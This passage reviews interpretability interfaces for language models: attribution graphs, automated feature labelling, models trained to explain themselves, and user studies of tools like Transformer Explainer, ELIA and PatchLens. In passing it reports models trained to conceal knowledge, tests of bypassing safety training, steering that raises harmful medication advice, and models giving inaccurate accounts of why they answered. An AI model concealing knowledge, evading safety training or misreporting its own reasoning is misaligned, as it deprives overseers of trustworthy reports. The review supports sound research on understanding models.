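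In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure matters to interface designers because users can click on any word, including those without a good explanation. The researchers were judging their own method and had no fixed standard for "satisfying", so a stricter judge might well have counted fewer. They also describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes, each covering only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Kamath and colleagues have since added attention to the graphs, which should have raised the figure for some kinds of prompt.

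The share can also vary within one kind of task. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, researchers found features for the planned rhyme word in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word. The graph can't distinguish these cases, so a step's absence from the graph is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

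Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours. Follow-up tests can take longer. These times are for the method's developers, who say their interface takes some time to master. At two hours per token, reading the graphs for a 200-token reply would take about ten weeks of full-time work.

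### Letting a language model read the graph

The slowest step is deciding which features belong together and what to call each group. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave this job to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. It used five passages and the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses to describe the features in graphs for Gemma 2 2B. It then sorted the descriptions into groups, assigned leftover features and merged duplicates. This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

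They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model saw the description of a group and had to pick out the one feature description out of ten that belonged to it. In the other, it had to find the five passages out of ten that activate a feature in the group:

| Who made the groups | Finds the feature (chance 10%) | Finds the passages (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
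| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, from the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, from the top 100 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, from all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first column favours GPT-5 mini, because it sorted features by the same kind of description that the test uses, whereas people often group features by their role in the graph. The second column is a fairer comparison, and GPT-5 mini and people are about equal there. Neither test measures whether a group matters for the model's answer.

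In a test on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group of features for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97. Of the graphs for the other three questions, two contained a feature for this step that the method missed, and one had none. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activity made the right answer more likely, so the groups do influence the answer. But researchers already knew what to look for in these questions. The known mechanism for arithmetic is more intricate, and the labels were too coarse to describe it.

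Patel and colleagues also tried an open search. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and read the ten rated highest, two of which were interesting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When sampled further, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. Two finds from 1,000 graphs is a low yield but affordable at these prices, and the other 990 graphs may include interesting ones that GPT-5.4 rated too low.

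### Checking groups against causes

Arora and colleagues group components by which input words activate them and which outputs they promote, instead of by the passages where they are active. A language model describes each group's inputs and outputs, and another model predicts the underlying numbers from the descriptions. On eight groups from the Dallas graph, the language model's descriptions of inputs did about as well as an expert's, with average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779, and its descriptions of outputs did better, at 0.812 against 0.648. However, the researchers used the same score to pick the best of 20 descriptions from the language model, while the expert apparently had one attempt.

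Arora and colleagues also applied the method to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Setting a group labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, as its label would suggest. But switching off the group labelled "urgent medication reminders" reduced the share to 0%, which its label doesn't explain. They think this group is really responsible for following instructions in general.

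Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, test each feature on four or five new prompts before naming it. They named one feature "Say (capital)" because, on the new prompts, it was active on "is", "as" and "the", always just before "capital". On the original Dallas prompt, it was active on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. This check takes little enough compute for an interface to run it in the background whenever a user opens a feature.

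To test the names, the researchers suppressed the groups for one state, strengthened the groups for Texas, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of the 49 other states with automatically made groups for Texas, and for 38 with human-made ones. It worked for only 6 with the features that had the most influence in the graph, and for none with random features. This is good evidence that the names pick out the right features, which influence scores alone don't do. The comparison with human-made groups is less informative, because the automatic method made the groups for the other 49 states in both cases.

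How well the method worked depended on the topic. Swaps succeeded 72.8% of the time across all pairs of states and 77.8% for book characters and their authors, but only 41.7% for products and company founders and 18.9% for paintings and painters. Random features succeeded at most 7.6% of the time on any topic. All these rates are on the high side because Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked. They did the same for the random features, so the search does not explain the gap.

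### Asking questions about a graph

*Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, lets users ask about a graph in plain language, for example whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features. Language-model agents follow the graph's arrows, inspect features and run steering tests before answering.

Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks: finding irrelevant features that a classifier relies on, extracting knowledge from models trained to conceal it, and bypassing a model's safety training. It matched or outperformed task-specific methods that don't use the graph. These tasks measure whether the agents reach a correct or useful result, not whether they describe the mechanism correctly. An agent could guess a hidden word correctly and then give a false account of how the graph led to it. A user who wants to know why a model wrote "Paris" would therefore still need to check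 the features that the agents cite.

### Training models to explain themselves

A model can also learn to describe its own internals without a graph. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by inserting a feature's direction where the model normally receives a word, and rewarding it for producing the feature's existing label. On features it hadn't seen in training, another language model graded its descriptions 76 out of 100 for similarity to the existing labels, compared with 59 for copying the label of the most similar known feature. The trained model's descriptions also predicted the features' real activity slightly better than the labels it had learned from (a correlation of 0.45 versus 0.43). It seems to have averaged out some of the labels' errors, but its descriptions still leave most of the activity unexplained.

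They also trained models to predict the results of experiments. In one task, the model had to say how its answer would change if an internal state came from another prompt, such as one about Rome instead of Paris. In the other, it saw a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B" and had to say what it would answer without the hint. The table shows how often each explainer was exactly right about Qwen3-8B:

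| Explainer | Replacing an internal state | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Simply asking a chatbot for its reasons can be misleading. The untrained model said in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it did change the answer in about half of them.

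Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, so explaining a model well may depend on having similar internal states, not on being the same model. Training changes the explainer but not the model it describes, so a company that offered such explanations would be running two versions of its model, one to answer and one to explain.

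Predictions about how a hint affects a model's answer deserve more trust than descriptions of its features. Li and colleagues graded the predictions against the model's actual answers without the hint, and a user who doubts a prediction can delete the hint and ask again. They graded the feature descriptions against labels that are often wrong, or against another model's predictions.

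## Whether people understand the displays

Researchers have mostly checked labels, graphs and written explanations against models or other language models. A few studies have instead put such displays in front of students or members of the public and asked them questions. These studies often use the word "understanding" for three different outcomes:

- **Reading the display:** the person can say what is on the screen, for example that a dark cell over "Tower" means a high score.
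- **General knowledge:** the person learns how language models work, for example that they produce one token at a time.
- **Understanding a particular answer:** the person can say why this model answered "Paris" to this prompt.

Someone can achieve one of these without the others. A person may read a heatmap perfectly even though it misrepresents the model. Someone who can define queries and keys may not know which heads carried "Paris" to the end of the sentence.

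The table sorts four studies by what their questions measured. Three tested ELIA, Transformer Explainer and PatchLens. The fourth, *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025), tested interactive lessons about AI, including one on language models.

| Study | People | Subject of the questions | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIA | 18 | What each analysis page showed | Reading the display |
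| Transformer Explainer | 90 | The parts of a transformer and what they do | General knowledge |
| PatchLens | 61 | How chatbots produce text | General knowledge |
| Zhao and colleagues | 605 | Risks in real uses of AI, and remedies | General knowledge |

None of the four tested whether people could correctly explain a particular answer, though helping them do so is the main purpose of an attribution interface. This is hard to test because the researchers must already know the correct explanation. The correct explanation is known for a few models, such as the beer-review classifiers that could only be relying on "a" and "the". Researchers could show people a display for one of these models and ask what the model relied on.

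### Transformer Explainer against a blog post and a video

Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2 in the browser and draws the flow of tokens through attention heads and feed-forward layers to the next-token probabilities. Users can type their own text and change the sampling settings. More than 563,000 people had used it by March 2026, according to Georgia Tech's *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math than Human*.

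Cho and colleagues first asked 145 people to compare the tool with a static blog post, and 74% preferred the tool. But some didn't know where to start looking, so the researchers added a 20-step guide that explains each concept and highlights the relevant part of the screen.

They then randomly assigned 90 people to the improved tool, a blog post about GPT-2 or a popular video series. All the participants knew little about generative AI and wanted to learn. The researchers cut the blog post and videos down to the material all three resources shared. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes, then answered seven multiple-choice questions from memory, on topics such as what queries, keys and values do and how temperature affects the generated text.

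People who used the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven, which was significantly better than the blog and video groups (p = 0.021 for each). These were one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for the tool. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values to 0.042, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The tool's advantage in ratings of the learning experience (p = 0.026 and 0.033) would no longer be significant after the same doubling. The evidence that people learned more is therefore reasonably good, though it passes the two-sided threshold only narrowly.

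Cho and colleagues also excluded 38 of the original 128 participants. To stay in the study, people had to answer at least two of three simple questions about their material, spend more than five minutes on it and not rush the quiz. This sensibly screens out inattentive online participants, but it also removes people who gave up on the tool. Each group had its own check questions, so the filter may have been stricter for some groups than others.

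The tool's advantage varied by topic. Its users did better than blog readers on output probabilities and better than video viewers on the overall structure of the model. On attention, they did better than both, but the differences narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Their scores were comparatively low on feed-forward layers, the only topic without its own interactive element. Cho and colleagues see this pattern as a sign that interaction helped people learn. That is plausible, but feed-forward layers may be harder to understand.

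The quiz tested general concepts immediately after the session, so it did not measure how much people remembered later or whether they could explain a prediction.

### ELIA and the gap between novices and experts

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* describes a tool whose developers asked people about the displays themselves. ELIA analyses OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on three pages. One page shows a heatmap that scores input words against output words. Another compares the model's internal state for the prompt with its states for known tasks, such as naming capitals. The last shows a graph of features. On each page, a second model, Qwen2.5-VL, writes an explanation from the picture and the data.

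Eighteen computer science students used all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Novices scored 0.95 on average, people with intermediate experience 0.98 and experts 1.00. The correlation between experience with language models and score was not significant (0.30, p = 0.23). The developers conclude that the AI-written explanations helped narrow the gap between novices and experts.

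The study doesn't support this conclusion. With only 18 people, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, and only a correlation of roughly 0.47 or more would have been statistically significant. Novices also got less than half a question wrong out of nine on average, so experts could hardly have done much better.

The bigger problem is that every participant saw the AI-written explanations. To show that these explanations narrowed a gap, the developers would have needed a second group that didn't see them, and novices in that group would have had to fall further behind. Participants also often relied on the person running the session for context, which may have raised their scores. Computer science students who are new to language models still have an advantage over most of the public.

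The students' opinions of the individual displays are more useful to designers. They gave the heatmap a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study. The full feature graph often overwhelmed them, but they praised a smaller view that shows only the connections of one chosen feature. Layered displays usually start with coloured words because they seem easiest, and the heatmap result casts some doubt on that choice. However, ELIA's heatmap shows a score for every pair of input and output words, which is harder to read than a prompt coloured for a single word.

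ELIA also marks the claims in its explanations as verified or contradicted, in three steps:

1. The explanation model splits its own text into separate claims.
2. A program compares claims about numbers with the stored results of the analysis, for example by checking whether a word scored above a threshold.
3. For claims about meaning, the explanation model judges whether they are plausible given those results.

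Between 87% and 100% of the claims passed, depending on the type of analysis. But the checker compares the text with the analysis data, not with OLMo-2's computation. If the heatmap wrongly attributed the answer "Paris" to the word "is", a sentence repeating the mistake would pass. Users therefore still need other evidence that the analysis describes the model correctly, even when a claim is marked "verified".

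Some claims about meaning may not even match the picture. On the prompt "The capital of France is", the checker passed a claim that the late layers act as a "decision-making hub", because this fits a general principle that late layers combine information. The same claim could pass on almost any prompt. The checker also used that principle to pass a claim that strong feature activity suggests the model is confident, although the analysis could have shown the model's probability for "Paris".

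In a separate test on OLMo-2, the developers found that switching off features and paths from the graphs changed the output's probability much more than switching off random ones. This is evidence that the graphs contain components that affect the output, but it doesn't test whether the sentences describe those components accurately. The transcoder used to build the graphs has only 512 features per layer, which may be one reason for labels as broad as "country-related terms".

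### What 13 philosophers made of the logit lens

PatchLens shows much more of the model's internal state than Transformer Explainer does. Its grid has a row for each token in the prompt and a column for each layer, and each cell shows the token decoded with the logit lens from the model's state at that token and layer. Users can perform activation patching by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's, then see whether the answer changes.

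Before designing it, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students ran the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B in a programming notebook, then investigated a question of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One of them wrote a list of pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", ending with "pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot".

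The student could read this result but didn't know how to draw conclusions about the model from it. A researcher would probably compare results for dozens of occupations, whereas someone using an interface out of curiosity may stop after one. To understand an answer, users therefore need to know what a single result can show, as well as how to read the display.

Workshop participants also had trouble reading the display. Ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and participants struggled to connect the usual chart of layers and positions with the residual stream. They were also confused that the model makes a prediction at every position in the prompt, not just at the end.

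Participants' confidence in explaining how models generate text rose in some cases but fell among those who had been the most confident. Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as people correcting an inflated view of their own knowledge, partly because the same people were making competent observations. This is reasonable, but the workshop had no knowledge test that could confirm it.

A pilot with ten more philosophy students showed that the first version of PatchLens was hard to use. Nine of them completed a standard usability questionnaire, rating PatchLens 51.9 out of 100 on average, below the benchmark of 68. In response, the researchers added a guided tour and more explanations.

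### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

The main study compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer. Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned people with no formal background in AI to one of the tools and analysed the results of 61, most of whom used generative AI at least several times a week. After using the tool, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions on topics that either tool could teach, such as what text a model receives in a long conversation and why a chatbot might cite a court case that doesn't exist.

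| Result | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

PatchLens users scored 1.22 points lower on average than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% interval from −2.78 to 0.34. The data are compatible with Transformer Explainer being better by almost three questions, with no difference, or with PatchLens being better by a third of a question. A large advantage for PatchLens on this quiz is therefore unlikely, but the result does not show that the tools teach equally well or that seeing a model's internal states is useless.

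The study was too small to be conclusive. It could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 questions or more. Detecting a difference of 1.22 with the same design would take about 200 people.

The estimate also depends on which questions and participants are included. One question used the word "weights", which Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens lesson doesn't. Without that question, the difference shrinks to 0.91 out of 12. Including the six people the researchers excluded shrinks it to 0.54 out of 13. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI from the start, but adjusting for initial differences between the groups left the estimate almost unchanged, at 1.28. The Transformer Explainer group scored higher in every version of the analysis, but none of them was conclusive.

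None of the 13 questions asked what a cell in the grid means or what a successful patch shows. Such questions would have been unfair to people who had used Transformer Explainer, but without them the study didn't measure people's ability to investigate a particular answer, the skill PatchLens seems most likely to improve.

What people did with the tools provides some evidence of this. The 21 PatchLens users who wrote prompts from scratch produced 78 different ones, while the Transformer Explainer group produced only one such prompt. Nearly all the other prompts in that group just added words to the tool's default sentence. PatchLens users often reused a type of question from the lesson with their own content. In one of the lesson's prompts, the user mentions naming a favourite colour earlier and leaves the model to fill it in. The model can only guess, because it has only the prompt to go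 on. One participant tried the same thing with a favourite kind of pet.

This very large difference isn't necessarily due to the grid or to patching. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each unit of its lesson suggests that users try their own, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example on the screen. Adding similar suggestions to Transformer Explainer might have produced much of the same behavior. Users who wrote their own prompts also didn't necessarily interpret the results correctly.

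PatchLens users reported lower mental demand, the only one of four experience ratings that clearly differed between the groups. Ten of the 32 rated it below 7, compared with two of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Lower demand is better if people learn as much, but the quiz can't show whether they did.

The two groups also complained about different things. About a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. Only 9% of PatchLens users mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge, compared with 45% of Transformer Explainer users. These percentages are only a rough guide, because they come from short written comments and the two people who classified them often disagreed at first. They still suggest that some of the difficulty people have with model internals comes from how a tool presents them.

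### Feeling informed and being informed

People's ratings of their own understanding would have been misleading in several of these studies. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, people who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as people who used the tool, but did worse on the quiz. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted not remembering the details. A smooth narrative may make a topic feel familiar without helping people recall it.

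The PatchLens study shows a similar pattern. PatchLens and Transformer Explainer users rated their understanding almost equally, but PatchLens users answered 57% of the questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users 67%. To compare ratings with accuracy, Lincroft and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100%. On average, PatchLens users' ratings were 4.8 percentage points above their accuracy, and Transformer Explainer users' were 10.5 points below.

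These figures don't prove that PatchLens makes people overconfident. A rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't mean that a person expects to answer half the questions correctly, and the difference in accuracy between the groups is uncertain. People who rated themselves higher overall did tend to score higher (correlations of 0.44 and 0.52). But 15 of the 61 people gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics, so their ratings could not show which topics they had misunderstood.

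The researchers also asked people, before and after the session, whether they could explain why a model gave one response rather than another. This question comes closest to testing whether people understand a particular answer, but it measures only their confidence. Confidence rose for more PatchLens users than Transformer Explainer users, but the comparison was inconclusive.

Zhao and colleagues found that people rated their AI literacy higher after an interactive lesson on language models, at 3.77 out of 5 compared with 3.56 before, but scored lower on questions about the topic. The lesson let people hide a word in a sentence and see which words a model would put there. Scores also fell in the groups that read a non-interactive PDF version or had no lesson, so the lesson probably didn't cause the fall. The second set of questions may just have been harder. The ratings also covered everyday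 skills such as using AI applications, so they didn't measure quite the same thing as the questions.

Enthusiasm for a display is also a poor measure of whether people understand it. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) found that people gave a helpfulness rating of 5.98 out of 7 to a display of a chatbot's internal trait scores, although it had no measurable effect on how they designed the chatbot. To find out whether users understand a screen, developers therefore have to test them. The tool could include a short question, such as asking what a patch has shown before revealing the answer. Several video viewers in Cho and colleagues' study asked for quizzes or activities along the way.

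### Design lessons and the evidence for them

These studies compared whole tools, so none shows what any single design choice contributed. Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that their design changed many things at once, and they offer their advice as considerations rather than rules. Some of the design lessons below have much more evidence to support them than others.

The recommendation to let users change something and see the result has been partly tested. The best evidence for it is Transformer Explainer's advantage over the blog post and video. Of the 30 people who used Transformer Explainer, 26 named interactivity as one of its most helpful aspects. But they were changing the prompt and the sampling settings, not the model's internal states.

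The case for letting users change internal states rests mostly on judgement. Several workshop participants asked for a way to test whether the model actually used what the logit lens showed. In *Interpretative Interfaces*, Benabdallah (2026) goes further and argues that manipulating a model's internal states builds understanding better than reading explanations does. The paper proposes an interface where users follow a token through the layers of GPT-2 and annotate what they see, much as medieval readers annotated manuscripts. The prototype is still in development and hasn't had a user study. PatchLens does let users change internal states, but its quiz results neither confirm nor refute Benabdallah's argument.

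Displays should guide people before letting them explore freely, though this has been tested mainly in other subjects. Lincroft and colleagues point to research on teaching with simulations, which found that people learn more from guided exploration than from unguided exploration. The evidence for language models is weaker. Transformer Explainer's users rated the guide as its most helpful feature, and complaints about not knowing where to look almost disappeared after Cho and colleagues added it, but they did not compare quiz scores with and without the guide. Zhao and colleagues recommend guided examples for language models because results on that topic were poor, but they didn't test any.

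PatchLens starts with prompts that the researchers have checked, so a learner's first patch produces a clear result. A beginner can't tell a patch that changes nothing from a broken tool, even though that result can be informative to a researcher. The prompts people wrote afterwards suggest that they learn from the examples which questions to ask. Designers should therefore include examples that test an explanation as well as ones that confirm it. Someone who sees only successful patches from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum may never think to reverse the patch or try another landmark.

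The recommendation to show internal states as readable tokens rests on the designers' judgement. It came from the workshop, where participants asked for a more direct, token-by-token view. PatchLens users drag the same words they read, so they don't have to translate between a chart and the model. But no experiment has compared this grid of words with an ordinary heatmap, and 38% of PatchLens users still mentioned difficulty interpreting the display, compared with 24% of Transformer Explainer users.

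Readable tokens can also make a state seem clearer than it is. A cell that contains "France" shows only the token that the logit lens ranks highest at that point, but it looks like a thought the model had.

**Gradual detail (designers' judgement).** ELIA's users preferred seeing one feature's connections over seeing the full graph, which supports showing detail gradually. Two people in the PatchLens pilot found its grid crowded. The researchers kept it dense so that users could see a prediction develop across all the layers, and participants in the main study complained about the layout again. A compromise would be to open with a few layers and let users add the rest. PatchLens already lets users skip layers, but no study has tested which starting view works best.

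**Each limit should appear beside the result it qualifies (designers' judgement).** Lincroft and colleagues argue that people won't connect a warning with a result if they read the two at different times. If a patch changes "Rome" to "Paris", for example, the screen could show a note next to the new answer saying that the test covered one layer, one position and one pair of prompts, and that the same information may exist elsewhere in the model. PatchLens does this only in part, which its developers suspect contributed to the gap between people's ratings and their scores. The same principle would improve ELIA, which could replace "verified" with "matches the heatmap". No study has measured whether notes like these change what people conclude.

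**Few technical terms (designers' judgement).** The PatchLens lesson teaches "token" and "next-token prediction" and avoids most other technical terms. Its users complained less about jargon, probably for this reason, and still scored above chance on every topic. But the question about weights shows that people may understand an idea and still not recognise it in the words other tools use.

**Interfaces should warn people that the model is not the chatbot they know (designers' judgement).** Some workshop participants doubted that the logit lens was relevant to their questions, because they were inspecting a base model that continues text instead of an assistant that answers. PatchLens now explains the difference before the first experiment. Lincroft and colleagues consider it harder to design for people's return to their usual chatbot, which may add hidden instructions, search results or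 notes from earlier conversations to what they type. Someone who has just learned how Llama completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" could easily overlook these additions when working out why their chatbot gave a strange answer.

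## Whether explanations help people predict a model and rely on it appropriately

In simulatability experiments, people predict what a model will do on new or altered inputs, once without explanations and once with them. If they get 60 of 100 predictions right without explanations and 66 with them, the explanations raised their accuracy by six percentage points. The studies of PatchLens, ELIA and similar tools didn't include this test.

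Testing whether an explanation helps people predict a model's answers is stricter than asking whether the explanation was clear, because a false or useless explanation can be clear too. Someone who reads that the model answered "Paris" because of the word "Eiffel" may find the explanation clear but still not know what the model would answer about the tower's replica in Las Vegas. Predictions can also be checked against the model's actual answers, while there is no comparable check for clarity.

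### Small gains on early classifiers

Prediction tests are easy to get wrong because an explanation can reveal the answer. In three earlier studies, people saw explanations of the same items they had to predict, and an explanation might list a 93% probability of "positive". *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), which reviews this work, mentions a study in which people predicted a model's output from the explanation alone and found attention-based explanations useful. This shows that the explanation contained information about the output, but not that anyone learned how the model behaves on other inputs.

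In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal showed people examples with explanations, then tested how well they predicted the model's outputs on new inputs. They compared this accuracy with people's accuracy after seeing the same examples without explanations. They also balanced the test items so that the model was wrong on half of them. Their film-review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so on ordinary reviews a careful reader could score about 81% by judging the review and ignoring the model. A reader who did the same on the balanced items would score 50%.

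The study collected 2,166 predictions of two classifiers' outputs from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The study tested five kinds of explanation. LIME scores a few words or attributes by their influence, Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output, Prototype shows a similar known case, and Decision Boundary lists small edits that would change the output. Composite combines all four.

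The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns and the last two split the same answers in different ways.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
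| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes, LIME on income records and Prototype on altered inputs, are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold by chance. On film reviews, the task closest to a language model's, no method clearly helped, but the margins of error are around ten points either way, so a useful gain is still possible. LIME received the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.78 out of 7, although it improved accuracy there by only one point.

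One failure involved the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the classifier had rated as positive. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the altered one. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions were right. An attribution display that highlights "Eiffel" has the same weakness, because it doesn't show the user what the model would do without the word.

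### A correct formula that made errors harder to spot

Unfaithful explanations might account for such small gains. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ruled out that cause in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by showing some participants the model itself. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two of an apartment's attributes or all eight, but everyone saw the same predictions for the apartments in the main comparisons.

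People who saw the two-attribute formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates, but on ordinary apartments they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-attribute model. On average, people would have done better to copy the model's estimates than to adjust them.

People who could see the model's formula also did worse when the model made a serious mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the second and third bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to a tenth.

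Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment, and that having just predicted the model's high estimate raised their own estimates. Two further experiments fit this explanation. When people wrote down their own price before seeing the model, seeing the formula no longer did harm. In the last experiment, a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms improved people's estimates and removed the significant difference between those who saw the formula and those who didn't.

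An attribution graph is far more complex than a formula with two numbers, so it could easily distract users more. Even the eight-attribute formula seems to have been too much to take in, because people who saw it were the worst at predicting the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, and having users commit to their own answer first. Both ideas would suit a layered display. But these experiments used one pricing task and one kind of model, and a user who wants to know where "Paris" came from may behave differently from someone estimating a price.

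### Explanations that a language model writes about itself

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) applied the prediction test to a large language model. The explanations were text that GPT-4 wrote about its own answers, not displays of attention heads or features.

Each of the 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation, which was either its step-by-step reasoning or a justification written after the answer.

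With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, an increase of more than a quarter of the scale. The accuracy gain is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that explanations help people predict the model. If the answers were independent of each other, chance alone could easily shift the difference by five points in either direction. The rise in confidence is much larger, but some of it may come from seeing the questions a second time, since no group went through both phases without explanations.

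The effect also depended on the follow-up question. The largest gain, from 76% to 82%, was on follow-ups that added relevant facts. When the follow-up reversed an assumption, for example by replacing a king with a president, people got 36% right without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. Other explanations misled them with a plausible detail. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

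The researchers ran the same test with language models in place of people. Explanations improved the stronger model's predictions by about 15 points and the weaker model's by about 31, compared with two points for people. The language-model judge's predictions matched people's individual predictions only about 60% of the time. A developer who tested explanations on language models alone would have greatly overestimated their value to people.

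### What people see in highlighted words

A highlight can help people predict a model only if they read it as intended. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people do this, using 50 online workers and 150 sentences from English reviews. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one marked word in each sentence had been to the model. The researchers had coloured the words at random, so the colours were the only information participants had about a word's importance to the model.

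Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. People also rated longer words as more important than short ones with the same colour, up to a length of about eight letters, probably because longer words fill a larger coloured area. They rated words in long sentences as less important. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly rated what they themselves would have found important instead of what they were asked to rate.

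A German version with 25 participants confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length. It also found effects of a word's position in the sentence and its capitalization, which the English study had not found. In a third study, Schuff and colleagues replaced the random colours with real attribution scores, and word length still had an effect. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the word-length effect on Wikipedia texts with both random and real scores.

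In the Eiffel Tower prompt, these distortions would probably make "Eiffel" look more important than "in" even if both had the same colour. Bar charts partly correct this. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the coloured boxes with bars, the effect of word length disappeared.

One participant gave a red full stop a rating of only 3 because they couldn't see why punctuation would matter. But the highlight may be correct, because a full stop in a language model can hold information that attention heads copied there from earlier words. Better colours won't stop readers from dismissing such a highlight based on common sense.

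People may also make up a reason for a highlight they don't understand. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, showed eight people hotel reviews and a classifier's prediction of whether each was fake. The classifier treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review. When the screen only highlighted such words, all eight participants were confused. They tried to work out why the words were highlighted, then either ignored them or settled on explanations that had no basis in the model.

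When each highlight came with a description of a pattern, such as "fake reviews often use prominent place or brand names", participants stopped guessing about single words and considered whether the pattern fitted the review. In a larger study of 220 people, those who had seen the described patterns were significantly better at spotting fake reviews without the classifier's help than those who had seen only the highlighted words.

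This is encouraging for displays that label each feature. But the descriptions in the 2025 study were language models' guesses about what the words had in common. Qu and colleagues tested whether these descriptions help to detect fake reviews, not whether they describe how the classifier works. A description can therefore be useful for judging hotel reviews even if it describes the classifier poorly. The same is true of feature labels, and a wrong label also risks giving users a false explanation, whereas an unexplained highlight would leave them puzzled.

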